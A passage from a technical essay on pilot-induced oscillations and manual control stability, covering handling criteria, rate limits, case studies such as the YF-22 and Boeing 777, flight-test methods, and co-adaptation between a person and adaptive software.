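| Pilots' ratings for oscillation | 1, 1, 1 | 4, 4, 4 |

The handling ratings use the Cooper–Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10. A rating of 8 means the pilot needs considerable effort just to keep control, and 10 means the pilot will lose control during part of the task. In the second aircraft, the pilots encountered several pilot-induced oscillations, which are sustained or growing oscillations caused by the pilot's own efforts to control the aircraft.

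With the first aircraft, a pilot can raise the gain and keep the loop stable as long as the crossover frequency stays below 6.17 radians per second. With the second, the limit is 3.54. The National Research Council puts the resulting difference in attainable performance at a factor of 1.75. It also measures how far the pilot can raise the gain after beginning to have real control over the aircraft's natural pitching motion. An aircraft that is not prone to severe oscillation should allow at least a threefold increase from that point, but the second aircraft allows only about a twofold increase.

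Three ratings for each of two aircraft, chosen to illustrate the point, cannot establish the maximum acceptable lag. But the ratings differ so much that chance is an unlikely explanation, and they are in the order the calculation predicts.

### Handling criteria

Bandwidth and phase delay summarise an aircraft's response without requiring a model of the pilot. The bandwidth is the lower of the two frequencies at which a pilot acting as a pure gain would have 45 degrees of phase margin and 6 decibels of gain margin, respectively. Bandwidth indicates how fast the pilot can correct errors without adding much compensation.

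Phase delay measures how steeply the lag grows beyond the point of instability. If φ is the aircraft's lag in radians,

phase delay = (φ(2ωp) − π)/(2ωp).

Doubling the frequency from ωp adds about 38 degrees of lag for the first aircraft in the table and about 77 degrees for the second, even though the doubling covers a smaller range of frequencies in the second. A pilot who controls the second aircraft a little too aggressively therefore approaches instability much more abruptly.

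The Neal–Smith criterion, from 1970, includes a model of the pilot. The analyst gives the model a fixed delay (0.3 seconds in the original version), specifies how quickly the closed loop must follow a command, and adjusts the model's gain, lead and smoothing to meet that requirement. The results are the lead the model needed and the height of the resonance peak, which is the most the closed loop magnifies a command at any frequency. A large lead suggests that the aircraft will be hard work to fly, and a high peak suggests that it will oscillate.

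Failing one of these criteria is a good reason to change the design, but passing them is weak evidence that the aircraft is safe. By the usual criteria, the second aircraft above was "at best, borderline PIO-prone" (PIO is pilot-induced oscillation), but the pilots who flew it gave it some of the worst ratings on the scale.

*A Theoretical Basis for Adverse Aircraft-Pilot Coupling* (Bachelder and Aponso, 2022) concludes that no reliable quantitative method yet exists for predicting these oscillations. The criteria have to allow for uncertainty about which crossover frequency a pilot will choose and how the pilot will compensate. A criterion based on the aircraft's response can also miss problems that involve the pilot's arm. In roll ratchet, for example, an aircraft jerks from side to side two or three times a second, well above the usual crossover frequency of 0.5 to 1 cycle per second.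 Researchers have traced this mainly to the combined dynamics of the arm and the stick.

Bachelder and Aponso propose a new measure based on a pilot model that adapts and generates its own noise. Its predictions were consistent with earlier ratings of oscillation severity. Their own experiment covered 36 combinations of stick and aircraft properties but only one pilot, so it provides little evidence of how the measure would perform with other pilots. Pilots still need to test a new design in demanding tasks, where they have a reason to raise their gain.

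### Changing the machine

Removing delay should come first, because it helps regardless of how the person compensates. At a crossover frequency of 3.5 radians per second, each 0.05 seconds of delay reduces the phase margin by 10 degrees. A designer can remove only part of the delay. The National Research Council attributes about 0.1 of the 0.3 seconds in the example to the aircraft, and eliminating that part would raise the limit on the crossover frequency from 5.2 to 7.9 radians per second.

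The delay often comes from useful components. Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, examined the automatic pitch control of the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. In one model of it, the sensor and the filters that keep structural vibration out of the loop reduced the phase margin from 40 to 25 degrees. The designers recovered most of the lost margin by adding phase lead electronically, which generally amplifies high-frequency noise.

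The design of the control stick also affects stability. According to McRuer and Krendel, a stick that moves freely, without a centring spring, adds about 0.1 seconds of delay because the person must also control its position. A spring removes this delay, but Bachelder and Aponso cite simulator tests in which stiffer sticks made roll ratchet more likely. They also describe two flights by the same pilot in configurations that differed only by a delay of 55 milliseconds. Both configurations received ratings in the worst handling category, and the one without the delay oscillated continuously, though at a lower frequency. This suggests that something other than the delay was causing the oscillation, but one run per configuration by one pilot is not enough to show that removing the delay did harm.

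After reducing the delay, the designer can make the machine respond more like K/s near the crossover frequency. The person then reacts sooner and no longer has to supply lead. With the delays measured in 1965, changing the machine's response from K/s² to K/s raises the limit on the crossover frequency from 4.8 to 8.7 radians per second. McRuer and Krendel found that the lead a pilot must supply and the pilot's gain are the two strongest influences on handling ratings.

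Physical damping can produce this kind of response, but it adds weight or drag, or uses energy. Software can also produce it if the machine has suitable sensors. In either case, a person who only controls the improved machine gets no practice at supplying lead, but may need that skill if the damping fails.

Lowering control sensitivity is easier but less dependable, because a practised person compensates for it and the π/2 limit stays the same. It helps when the controls are so sensitive that small or involuntary movements have large effects. In a flight test quoted by Bachelder and Aponso, a pilot found an aircraft too abrupt and rated it 7. Engineers reduced the control sensitivity without changing anything else about the stick or the roll response, and the aircraft became "almost perfect".

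With low sensitivity, a person has to move the control further or push it harder for a large manoeuvre, and may reach the end of its travel. Designers often avoid this by making the sensitivity increase with the size of the input, but this can make the loop unstable when the person suddenly needs a large correction.

A display can also supply the lead. If it shows the error plus T times the error's rate of change, a machine of the form K/s² looks to the person like

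K(Ts + 1)/s².

At frequencies well above 1/T this is close to KT/s, so the person can respond in proportion to what they see. Drivers get a similar benefit from looking ahead. A point R metres down the road shows the car's present sideways error plus R/U times its rate of change, where U is the speed. Looking 30 metres ahead at 20 metres per second therefore gives a T of 1.5 seconds. *Control of Unstable Systems* (Allen, Hogue and Parseghian) includes a driver model with this effect, in which looking further ahead reduces lag at low frequencies.

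Measuring rates amplifies sensor noise, and a combined signal can hide the true error while it is still changing. A display that predicts the machine's motion can make up for a known delay, but its prediction will be wrong if the machine has changed, for instance after a failure. The display also cannot show a disturbance before the sensors detect it. A designer who adds such a display should therefore also show the actual error.

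The last option is an automatic inner loop, which measures the machine's motion and corrects it faster than a person could. Suppose the machine is K/s² and the inner loop feeds back its rate with a total gain of a. The person then controls

K/[s(s + a)],

which behaves like (K/a)/s at frequencies well below a. The inner loop must be considerably faster than the person. If a is 10 radians per second, it still adds 19 degrees of lag at 3.5 radians per second, about as much as a delay of 0.1 seconds.

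An inner loop becomes a safety problem if the person cannot control the machine without it. Stein (2003), in his published 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*, writes that when an aircraft loses such a controller, "you eject or you die". Even the best electronic equipment fails about once in every 1,000 to 10,000 hours of operation, so engineers install several copies and use the output that most of them agree on. Surviving f failures this way requires 2f + 1 copies, which means three for one failure and five for two.

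Copies with identical software can all fail at once because of the same design error. The X-29 therefore carried three analogue backups with simpler control laws in addition to its three digital channels. Different designs make voting harder, because healthy channels no longer agree exactly. Stein points out that if a controller accumulates its error, small differences between the channels' sensors also accumulate and eventually exceed any disagreement threshold.

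### Unstable machines

Some machines diverge when nobody controls them, and then the person needs enough gain as well as not too much. Take the machine K/(s − λ), whose deviation grows as e^(λt). Its divergence time constant is 1/λ, and the deviation doubles in 0.69/λ. Suppose the person acts as a gain with a delay, and let k be the gain of person and machine together:

L(ω) = k e^(−jωτ)/(jω − λ).

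To stop a slow drift, the correction must be stronger than the machine's own tendency to diverge, so k must exceed λ. The lag is 180° − arctan(ω/λ) + ωτ, with the last two terms converted to degrees. It falls below 180 degrees only if arctan(ω/λ) is greater than ωτ. Since arctan(x) is always less than x for positive x, this can happen only if 1/λ is greater than τ. The person can therefore control the machine only when

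λτ < 1.

The divergence time constant must be longer than the person's delay. The usable range of gain becomes very narrow well before the time constant falls to this limit. The table shows this narrowing for a delay of 0.3 seconds.

| Rate of divergence λ (per second) | Time to double | Lowest gain k | Highest gain k | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.39 s | 0.5 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| 1 | 0.69 s | 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
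| 2 | 0.35 s | 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.23 s | 3 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| 3.33 | 0.21 s | none | none | none |

When λ is 2, the gain can rise or fall by a factor of about 1.4 before a person in the middle of the range loses control. When λ is 3, a change of 8 per cent is enough.

Adding lead raises the limit in theory, but it also lengthens a person's delay. A computer can go further by predicting the machine's motion from a model, but no controller can be guaranteed to tolerate a proportional error in its model of the loop greater than e^(−λτ). This bound shrinks as the machine gets faster or the delay gets longer, from 37 per cent when λτ is 1 to 14 per cent when λτ is 2.

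*A "Critical" Tracking Task for Manual Control Research* (Jex, McDonnell and Phatak, 1966) turned this limit into the laboratory test that raises λ until the operator loses control. Measurements of the operators' describing functions confirmed that the task constrained their behaviour as intended, and that when they lost control depended mainly on their effective delay.

Allen and colleagues reviewed two decades of such experiments in simulators, aircraft and cars. Inexperienced people could generally handle divergence time constants longer than 0.5 seconds, and well-practised people could handle about 0.3 seconds. The ultimate limit was about 0.2 seconds with a steering wheel and 0.15 seconds with a stiff aircraft stick. The people tested knew what was coming, so these figures are too optimistic for someone whose machine suddenly becomes unstable.

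Stein explains the same difficulty in terms of how much a loop must magnify some disturbances in order to suppress others. Let

S(ω) = 1/(1 + L(ω)),

which is the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance at frequency ω. Feedback helps where |S| is below 1 and does harm where it is above 1. For loops whose response falls off fast enough at high frequencies, Hendrik Bode's integral states that the area under ln|S|, taken over all frequencies, is fixed. It is zero if the machine and controller are stable on their own. If they are unstable, it is π times the sum of their rates of divergence. Stein compares this quantity to dirt, which a ditch-digger can move from one place to another but can't get rid of.

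A designer might hope to spread the harm thinly over an unlimited range of frequencies. Real loops respond predictably only up to some frequency, which Stein calls the available bandwidth, Ωa. If the loop spreads the harm evenly up to that point, then

|S| = e^(πλ/Ωa).

This explains why a long stick is easier to balance on the hand than a short one. For a stick of length ℓ with its mass at the top, λ is √(g/ℓ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Stein assumes a person has an available bandwidth of about 2 cycles per second, or 12.6 radians per second. A 1-metre stick then gives an |S| of 2.2, and a 30-centimetre stick gives 4.2. At 4.2, the loop is so close to instability that minor imperfections in the person's control can make it unstable.

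The X-29 diverged at 6 radians per second at its most unstable, about as fast as the short stick. Stein estimated its available bandwidth at 40 radians per second. Allowing for the performance the designers wanted at low frequencies, he calculated that |S| must reach at least about 1.75, with a phase margin of no more than 35 degrees, but the military specification required 45. Several design teams had argued over whose controller was at fault. No controller could have met the requirement with that hardware, and the aircraft flew only because the authorities relaxed it.

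Grauer checked this calculation against detailed models of the aircraft. The figure of 40 radians per second was reasonable for the controller in one of the models, but it came mainly from the interaction between the actuators and the control law, rather than from structural vibration and the computer's sampling rate, as Stein had thought. The available bandwidth therefore depends partly on the controller, not only on the hardware. Across six models of the X-29, the relation between instability and peak |S| implied an average available bandwidth of only 21 radians per second.

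Grauer then applied the method to the X-59, a newer supersonic aircraft that is about half as unstable. An estimate based on its hardware predicted better robustness than the detailed models showed, but the gain and phase margins calculated directly from those models were acceptable. The integral can help identify an unreasonable requirement early but is too imprecise to replace a detailed calculation.

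As a rule of thumb, Stein suggests that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the rate of divergence. With his figure for a person's bandwidth, this would limit manual control to machines with a divergence time constant of 0.8 seconds or more. That leaves a sensible margin above the 0.5 seconds that inexperienced people can just about handle.

Even a loop with a good margin can recover only from deviations below a certain size, because every control has a maximum strength. If the deviation x follows

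dx/dt = λx + u,

and the control u cannot exceed U in either direction, then no action can bring x back once it is larger than U/λ. The time a person takes to notice a change matters a great deal here. Allen and colleagues quote typical detection times of 0.5 to 3 seconds for sudden changes in simple machines, and longer for more complicated ones. With a divergence time constant of 0.3 seconds, a deviation grows about fivefold in half a second and 28-fold in one second.

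Their everyday example is a car whose rear wheels lock during braking. Locked wheels provide no sideways force, so the back of the car tends to swing round, with a divergence time constant of 0.24 to 0.30 seconds for a typical front-wheel-drive car. In their model, a driver who keeps steering as before cannot stabilise the car, however strongly they respond to what they see. The driver has to respond more strongly to the rotation they feel, stop making slow trimming corrections and look further ahead. Even then, only a small range of gains works, but the driver needs to keep control for just a few seconds, and the car becomes less unstable as it slows.

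Allen and colleagues also tested drivers on a closed course in a car with adjustable brake balance. The drivers approached at about 40 miles per hour and tried to stop within 180 feet without leaving their lane. The car ended up furthest from its original heading when the rear wheels were most likely to lock, and closest to it when the front wheels locked first. Locked front wheels cannot steer, but the car keeps pointing forwards without the driver's help. Setting the brakes so that the front wheels lock first gives up some steering in an emergency but removes an instability that most drivers would have little chance of controlling.

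## Finding conditions under which stability is lost suddenly

The margins calculated so far apply to a loop whose parts respond in proportion to their inputs. If the pilot moves the stick twice as far, the aircraft responds twice as much, with the same lag. Real machines behave this way only within limits. An actuator has a maximum speed, the controls may become more sensitive towards the end of their travel, and flight software may switch to different control laws when the wheels touch the ground. A margin measured in gentle flying is therefore a poor guide to the loop's stability after the pilot makes a large correction or the software switches. Test pilots call this a cliff, because the aircraft can handle well until moments before they lose control.

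### Three categories of oscillation

The National Research Council's *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (1997) sorts pilot-induced oscillations by how far the loop departs from linear behaviour:

- In Category I, the linear category, the gain and lag of the aircraft stay essentially constant throughout. The usual causes are too much lag or too much control sensitivity.
- In Category II, the rate-limited category, an actuator reaches its greatest speed or the end of its travel. The rest of the aircraft remains essentially linear.
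- In Category III, the aircraft or the pilot changes from one mode of behaviour to another, so the analyst needs at least two models, one for each side of the change.

Klyde (2022), in *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Control Surface Rate Limiting*, explains how to recognise any pilot-induced oscillation in a recording. There is an oscillation, some response of the aircraft is about half a cycle out of step with the pilot's input, and the motion is large enough that the pilot notices it and it disturbs the task.

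Linear oscillations are often harmless, because a pilot can normally end one by letting go of the stick and learns to avoid them with practice. Of the 15 oscillations Saab recorded while testing its J-35 fighter in 1960, seven happened to pilots flying the aircraft for the first time. However, a pilot a few metres above a runway may be unable to let go, and a linear oscillation can then be as dangerous as any other.

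The categories overlap, and researchers disagree about where some causes belong. Earlier work placed oscillations that involve the pilot's arm in Category III, but Bachelder and Aponso argue from their simulator data that the arm behaves linearly even during these oscillations.

### How a rate limit adds lag

Suppose the pilot commands a control surface to follow the wave A sin(ωt). The surface has to move fastest as it passes through the centre, at a speed of Aω. It keeps up unless Aω exceeds its rate limit V, in which case it falls behind for part of each cycle. Once Aω reaches 1.86 times V, the surface moves at full speed all the time and reverses only when the command has turned back and met it.

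Its motion is then a triangular wave. In a quarter of a cycle the surface travels πV/(2ω), which is therefore its furthest distance from the centre. The command has fallen back to that value when the surface reverses, so

A cos(lag) = πV/(2ω), or lag = arccos(πV/(2Aω)).

| Speed demanded ÷ rate limit | Added lag | Size of the returning wave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0° | 1 |
| 2 | 38° | 0.64 |
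| 3 | 58° | 0.42 |
| 4 | 67° | 0.32 |

The lag depends on the size of the pilot's input, which never happens in a linear loop. A pilot who finds the aircraft slow to respond will naturally move the stick further, and this delays the response even more.

Klyde gives an example of an actuator that can move at up to 40 degrees per second and a command that oscillates at 5 radians per second, a little under one cycle per second. A command of 9 degrees requires a peak rate of 45 degrees per second, but the surface still moves almost exactly as it would without the limit. At 15 degrees, the limit adds about 25 degrees of lag, equivalent to nearly 0.09 seconds of delay. The formula above gives 33 degrees because it leaves out the actuator's own dynamics. The pilot may feel nothing unusual. On some older aircraft, the stick became heavier when the hydraulic valve reached its stop, but in a fly-by-wire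 aircraft, the pilot's commands travel electrically and the stick has no physical connection to the actuator.

A rate limit also makes the returning wave smaller, which helps stability. Whether the loop stays stable depends on how much margin it started with. The National Research Council's *Details of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Examples* (1997) adds a rate limit to the earlier example of precise tracking, which had a delay of 0.3 seconds and a phase margin of about 25 degrees. If the task requires inputs 10 to 20 per cent larger, the rate limit may use up the whole phase margin. This has the same effect as suddenly adding 0.12 seconds of delay, more than the aircraft itself contributed before.

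The crossover model makes it possible to calculate how large a disturbance such a loop can survive. Put the rate limit between the person and a machine that behaves like K/s, and suppose the surface moves at full speed all the time, swinging a distance D to either side. The swing repeats itself exactly if the surface meets the delayed command at the end of each stroke, which requires

D = Vτ/[2(1 − 1/(ωcτ))].

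Smaller swings die out and larger ones grow. If ωcτ is below 1 (a phase margin of more than 33 degrees), no such D exists, and the loop recovers from a disturbance of any size. The next table uses a delay of 0.3 seconds and a rate limit of 40 degrees per second.

| Crossover frequency | Phase margin | Swing beyond which the oscillation grows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 rad/s | 38° | none |
| 3.5 rad/s | 30° | 126° |
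| 4 rad/s | 21° | 36° |
| 4.5 rad/s | 13° | 23° |

No control surface swings through 126 degrees, so a pilot working at 3.5 radians per second is safe in practice. At 4.5 radians per second, many surfaces can easily swing through the critical angle. All of these loops are stable by the π/2 condition, and a gentle test would reveal no problem in any of them. The result fits the National Research Council's finding that onset in this kind of loop can be sudden only if the phase margin is already below 20 degrees.

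Few aircraft are as forgiving as K/s. The X-15 rocket plane oscillated severely in pitch as Scott Crossfield landed it after its first flight, an unpowered glide on 8 June 1959. The pitch damper was off, and the tail could move at only 15 degrees per second. Klyde applied the standard linear criteria to the aircraft in that condition, and it qualified as good and not prone to oscillation on all of them. The predicted frequency of instability was 5.31 radians per second, but the recording shows an oscillation at about 3.3. When Klyde included the rate limit and treated the pilot as a pure gain, the prediction fell to 2.64, with 45 degrees of added lag. Adding a reaction delay and some lead to the pilot model brought it to exactly 3.3. That agreement is weak evidence for the refined model, because Klyde inferred the pilot's lead from the observed frequency. The simpler model is more convincing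 because it brings the prediction much closer to the observed frequency without any such adjustment.

According to the National Research Council's *Aircraft-Pilot Coupling as a Current Problem in Aviation* (1997), analyses of severe oscillations almost always find control surfaces moving at their rate limits. This doesn't show that the limits started the oscillations, because any oscillation that grows for long enough will reach a rate limit, whatever caused it. Klyde also notes that an aircraft with enough phase margin can reach its rate limits without oscillating.

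### How a steeper command curve uses up the gain margin

Most fly-by-wire aircraft have controls that become more sensitive as the pilot moves the stick further. Let the slope be K1 for stick movements smaller than a, and K2 beyond that. For an input of size A greater than a, the ratio of peak output to peak input is

[K1 a + K2(A − a)]/A.

The National Research Council calls a K2 of three times K1 a typical moderate value. The ratio is then K1(3 − 2a/A), which equals 1.5 K1 when A is 4a/3. Moving the stick a third further than the point where the slope changes therefore uses up the whole gain margin of 1.5 that is typical of precise tracking. A describing function, which averages the gain over a whole sine wave, puts the threshold at nearly 1.6a. On either calculation, an ordinary increase in effort is enough to use up the margin. If K2 is less than 1.5 times K1, no input can do so, however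 large.

The situation is worse for a pilot who is already holding the stick beyond a, perhaps to keep the nose up. Every small correction around that position acts at the full slope K2, so the loop's gain is three times what it was near the centre.

### Four cases

In 1990 the US Navy tested whether an F-14 fighter could refuel in flight on its backup control system, which cut the maximum speed of the tail surfaces from 35 to 10 degrees per second. For commands oscillating at 4 radians per second, this lowers the largest amplitude the tail can follow without lagging from almost 9 degrees to 2.5. The test team knew that the limit might cause trouble, so the pilot approached the tanker in stages and assessed the handling at each distance. The handling was excellent up to about 5 feet from the refuelling basket. When the probe made contact, the aircraft began to pitch violently. The pilot cut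 the power and extended the speedbrakes, but before the probe came free the F-14 was above the tanker's tail and banked at 90 degrees. An aircraft observing from 500 feet to the side had to swerve to avoid it.

Instruments on a later flight, which ended similarly, showed why the gradual approach had revealed nothing. Until the last 2 or 3 feet, the pilot flew in formation on the tanker's fuselage, which allowed an error of about a foot. The pilot then aimed at the basket, which required accuracy to within inches, and the stick movements tripled in size within seconds. The team had varied the distance in small steps, but the danger came from the pilot's gain, which jumped at the end. The testers later blamed their own "naive reliance on incrementalism".

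In the second crash of Saab's JAS 39 fighter, during a public display over Stockholm, the limit on how fast the control surfaces could move delayed the aircraft's response to the pilot and also disabled the automatic stabilisation. The pilot rolled quickly to level the wings, which drove the surfaces to the end of their travel and then to their rate limit. The aircraft rolled further than the pilot expected, so the pilot reversed the stick and demanded full movement at full speed in the other direction. The same surfaces controlled pitch and carried out the computer's stabilising corrections, so those corrections no longer had any effect. The effective delay between the pilot moving the stick and the aircraft pitching rose from less than 100 milliseconds to about 800. The nose pitched up steeply, and the pilot ejected after 5.9 seconds.

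The π/2 condition shows how little the pilot could do. If the pilot contributes about 0.2 seconds of delay, the total delay rose from 0.3 seconds to 1 second, and the highest stable crossover frequency fell from 5.2 to 1.6 radians per second. An aircraft that diverges without its stabilising loop is even harder to control, because a person with a delay of 1 second can't control anything with a divergence time constant shorter than 1 second. The National Research Council describes the event as "ultimately non-oscillatory" because it ended in a single uncontrolled pitch-up.

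The YF-22, a prototype fighter, crashed at Edwards Air Force Base on 25 April 1992 during low passes for photographs. The first go-around was uneventful. On the second, the pilot raised the landing gear, which switched the pitch controls to a much more sensitive setting. Engineers had chosen that setting for high-altitude manoeuvres using thrust vectoring, which steers the aircraft by swivelling the engine nozzles. They had never analysed the setting for slow flight near the ground. The test procedures therefore required thrust vectoring to be off at low altitude, but the flight test team had left it on. The aircraft was about 40 feet above the runway when it began to pitch up and down, and it hit the runway after four or five cycles. The pilot survived, and at first thought that something on the aircraft had broken.

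The change in sensitivity and the rate limit probably worked together. Small stick movements now produced commands large enough to bring the tail close to its rate limit of 60 degrees per second. The oscillation ran at 0.67 cycles per second, so the tail could move at most 22 degrees in a quarter of a cycle (0.37 seconds). In the recording, the tail swung about 20 degrees to either side, so it must have been at its rate limit for nearly the whole event.

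The Boeing 777 oscillated on 24 July 1994, during the 35th landing of its test programme. After touchdown, the speedbrakes opened automatically and the nose dropped. The pilot pulled back sharply, the nose rose too far, and the pilot pushed forward. This happened twice more before the other pilot intervened and the nose wheel met the runway. The elevators reached their rate limit of 40 to 45 degrees per second. A similar oscillation followed later that day.

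Boeing found the cause by having a pilot try to capture and hold an exact pitch angle after touchdown, while the nose wheel was still in the air. This produced a small linear oscillation in the normal control mode but not in a simpler backup mode. The main difference between the modes was an integrator, a part of the control law that accumulates error and adds lag. Engineers reduced its gain from 8.0 to 3.0 at touchdown and changed the timing of the speedbrakes. When they repeated the exercise, the pilot captured 7.5, 6 and 5 degrees in turn without difficulty. The original event therefore began as a weakness of the first category, which the speedbrakes turned into an oscillation of the second. The National Research Council thinks one could also make a case for the third category, because the aircraft was switching from its flight control laws to its ground control laws.

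### Triggers

Each of these aircraft had flown without trouble until something triggered the oscillation. The trigger may come from the surroundings, such as turbulence, ice on the wings or the threat of a collision. It may also be a change in the aircraft, such as a failure or a switch of control mode. Even a loose seat has triggered oscillation, by altering the accelerations the pilot felt. The trigger can also come from the pilot, who may raise their gain under stress or concentrate on one cue and ignore the rest. When a pilot suddenly takes over from an autopilot, several of these triggers combine, particularly if the autopilot has been masking a change in how the aircraft handles.

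One trigger often leads to another. The 777's speedbrakes disturbed the aircraft, and the disturbance made the pilot pull hard. A designer who removes a trigger, as Boeing did by changing the timing of the speedbrakes, still has to deal with the underlying weakness, because a gust or a bounced landing could expose it.

### Testing a loop that includes a person

The National Research Council's *Precluding Adverse Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Events* (1997) recommends assuming that an aircraft is susceptible until tests show otherwise. Engineers should begin with the linear criteria and reapply them whenever the design changes. They should then list the combinations of flight condition, loading, control mode and failure, and work out what happens in each when the pilot makes large or inappropriate inputs. They should not leave out an input because "a pilot would never do that". The JAS 39 pilot,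 for example, moved the stick from one limit to the other because the aircraft had stopped responding as expected.

The tasks matter as much as the conditions. To raise the pilot's gain, they should demand precision and leave little time. The suggested tasks include:

- joining the refuelling basket without touching its webbing;
- holding formation to within 2 feet;
- flying along a runway at a height of about 5 feet;
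- landing on an exact spot after a last-moment change of aim point;
- capturing a pitch angle quickly, both in the air and after touchdown;
- disconnecting the autopilot in severe turbulence;
- tracking a random-looking target on a display.

The last of these is less realistic, but it lets the analyst measure the pilot's describing function. Turbulence and wind shear make most of the others harder. The pilot should fly aggressively and accept very little error.

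Ordinary precision tasks are less likely to expose problems caused by mode changes and failures, so testers have to trigger these events deliberately. They should examine every switch between control modes, including those that occur after a failure or when the aircraft leaves or touches the ground.

Saab developed a systematic method for finding delays that build up as the control surfaces fall behind the pilot's commands. The pilot, or a simulation, pushes the stick to its limit in pitch, holds it there for a set time, then moves it to the opposite limit until the aircraft reaches its greatest pitch angle, and back again, perhaps ten times. At each reversal, the stick also moves to one side, and the roll command is then slowly reduced while the pitch command stays at its limit. Testers repeat the sequence with different holding times and rates of reduction, and check whether the aircraft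 stays controllable. No pilot would fly like this on purpose, but the method reproduces the kind of delay that built up in the JAS 39.

Several pilots should fly every test, because the pilot's gain is part of what is being tested. None of the first five pilots to land the 777 had any difficulty. Boeing found several kinds of oscillation only when its customers' pilots flew the aircraft, and its own pilots could usually reproduce them afterwards. Test pilots adapt quickly and without noticing, so their comments on their first flight deserve particular attention. Airbus tries to use pilots who do not know the aircraft, test pilots who rarely provoke oscillations, and pilots with enough experience of oscillations to explain them to others. The National Research Council adds that at least one pilot should have a naturally high gain and be allowed to explore, though it concedes that programme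 managers seldom like this.

A flight experiment described by Klyde shows how much the choice of pilot can matter. Three test pilots flew a business jet with a simulated failure that made the controls weaker and limited their speed. Two of them regularly triggered a safety system that took control away from them. The third kept control throughout, though the aircraft's faults were still visible in the recordings. A programme that used only the third pilot could have concluded that the aircraft was safe.

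Testers should also follow up every odd result. In many of the cases the National Research Council reviewed, simulation or analysis had shown signs of trouble that engineers dismissed too early.

Correctly diagnosing an instability does not protect an aircraft until the fix is installed. About ten Airbus A320s had rolled from side to side while landing in gusty winds with partly extended flaps, and Airbus had written new software to reduce the problem. The authorities did not make it compulsory, and Northwest Airlines did not install it. In April 1995, one of Northwest's unmodified A320s rolled by up to 15 degrees either way for 30 seconds on its approach to Washington, while the captain made 12 large stick movements, most of them as far as the stick would go.

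### What simulators miss

After the YF-22 crash, investigators tried and failed to recreate the oscillation with pilots in a simulator that did not move. They already knew the aircraft, the manoeuvre and the outcome, so ordinary simulator testing before the flight would have been even less likely to find the problem.

A simulator on the ground can't reproduce most of the accelerations a pilot feels. Its visual display may be poor, and its computers add delays. The pilot also knows that nobody will be hurt, and so may never reach the gain they would 40 feet above a real runway. The National Research Council thinks that a very good display usually matters more than a moving cabin, because pilots with instrument training learn to rely on their eyes. An in-flight simulator, which is an aircraft that can imitate the handling of another, avoids many of these problems but is expensive to use.

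The experience with the 777 suggests that some simulations fail to reveal a fault because engineers choose the wrong task. The 777's simulator contained the fault that caused the landing oscillation, but engineers did not examine landing effectively beforehand because they assumed that a fixed simulator could not create the urgency needed to judge it. They later used a pitch-capture exercise, a demanding tracking task that supplied much of the missing urgency. The fault then appeared as heavier workload and less accurate control, though not as an oscillation that the pilot recognised.

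Ground simulators remain essential for testing mode changes and failures, since many of these are too dangerous to try first in the air. An oscillation in the simulator is a good reason to change the design, but finding none is weak evidence of safety, especially if the pilots flew only gentle tasks.

Records from ordinary service are not enough to find these conditions either. Nearly all fly-by-wire aircraft had at least one of these events during development, but airlines have reported very few. The National Research Council offers two explanations, which it calls speculative: manufacturers may have found and fixed the problems during testing, or events in service may go unrecognised. Pilots may be reluctant to report an oscillation that colleagues would see as poor flying. Flight recorders of the 1990s typically sampled most quantities once a second, so an oscillation like the YF-22's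 would appear at half its true frequency. A proper search would need at least ten samples a second.

### Later work and remaining gaps

Engineers now understand the rate-limited category best. They can calculate the added lag from the actuator's rate limit and bandwidth and the command's size and frequency. For a limit in series with a linear aircraft, they can also estimate the frequency of the oscillation. The National Research Council prefers to prevent the problem by designing the system so that commands never require an actuator to move faster than it can. It also advises designers to stop integrators from accumulating error after an actuator has reached its limit, because the integrator must unwind before the aircraft responds to a reversal, which adds further delay.

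Klyde developed a remedy for aircraft that can still reach their limits. A computer compares the actual position of a control surface with the position it would have in an ideal linear system. If the difference passes a threshold, the computer reduces the pilot's command so that the surface doesn't fall as far behind, and an active stick warns the pilot by pushing back against their hand. An earlier filter on the Space Shuttle reduced the pilot's commands according to their frequency, whether or not the surfaces were keeping up.

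Three test pilots tried the system in an in-flight simulator, in a landing task that began with the aircraft offset from the runway. With the rate limit alone, the pilots routinely ran into oscillations. Reducing the command improved performance for all three. The force on the stick clearly helped two, who had flown in crosswinds and turbulence. The third flew on a calm day with a gentler technique, so the difference could have come from either the pilot or the weather. The remedy also gives the pilot less control just when the pilot is asking for more, a drawback that a designer would need to examine.

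Klyde also tested a way to detect oscillations from the strength of the pilot's main stick movements and the lag of the aircraft at the same frequency. The results matched the pilots' ratings in 23 of 26 flight cases. Klyde examined the other three and concluded that the method had worked as intended. In two, the recordings show an oscillation that the pilot's rating did not reflect, and in the third a safety system had ended the run early. These explanations are plausible, but ratings that can be set aside whenever they differ from the method's results are not a strict test of it. All 26 cases also came from one aircraft and three pilots. A better test would fix the thresholds in advance and apply them to different aircraft.

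Mode changes are the largest remaining gap in predicting these oscillations. Klyde left them out of the thesis because they depend so much on the individual design that it is hard to get general results, but suggests they may become important for electric aircraft that take off vertically. Such an aircraft may change its control laws three or more times between hovering and cruising. Each change alters how the aircraft responds, and the pilot may keep flying it for several seconds as if it had not changed.

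## When the machine adapts as well as the person

A flight control system that switches between modes changes how the aircraft responds a few times per flight, at moments its designers know in advance. An adaptive controller adjusts its parameters while it operates, so it can change that response at any moment, by an amount that depends on what the pilot has just done. The pilot is also adapting, so each is adjusting to a system that includes the other. Testing either one while the other is held fixed can miss how they behave together.

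Suppose a cursor overshoots its target by x(k) millimetres on attempt k. The person removes a fraction a of the overshoot by moving the hand less next time, and the software removes a fraction b by lowering the cursor's sensitivity. Both respond to the same overshoot, so

x(k+1) = (1 − a − b) x(k).

If a is 1.2 and the software does not learn, an overshoot of 10 millimetres becomes −2, then 0.4, and soon disappears. Software with b = 1.2 does equally well with a person who does not learn. When both learn at these rates, the error is multiplied by −1.4 on each attempt, so it grows from 10 to −14 to 19.6. The limit of 2 from the example of the shower without delay applies to the sum of the two learning rates, and the software's designer chooses only one of them.

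The learning rates also determine how much of the correction the person makes. In a stable loop, that share is a/(a + b), where a is the person's rate and b is the software's. If the software learns nine times as fast as the person, the person makes only a tenth of the correction, so most of the overshoot returns if the software goes back to its original settings.

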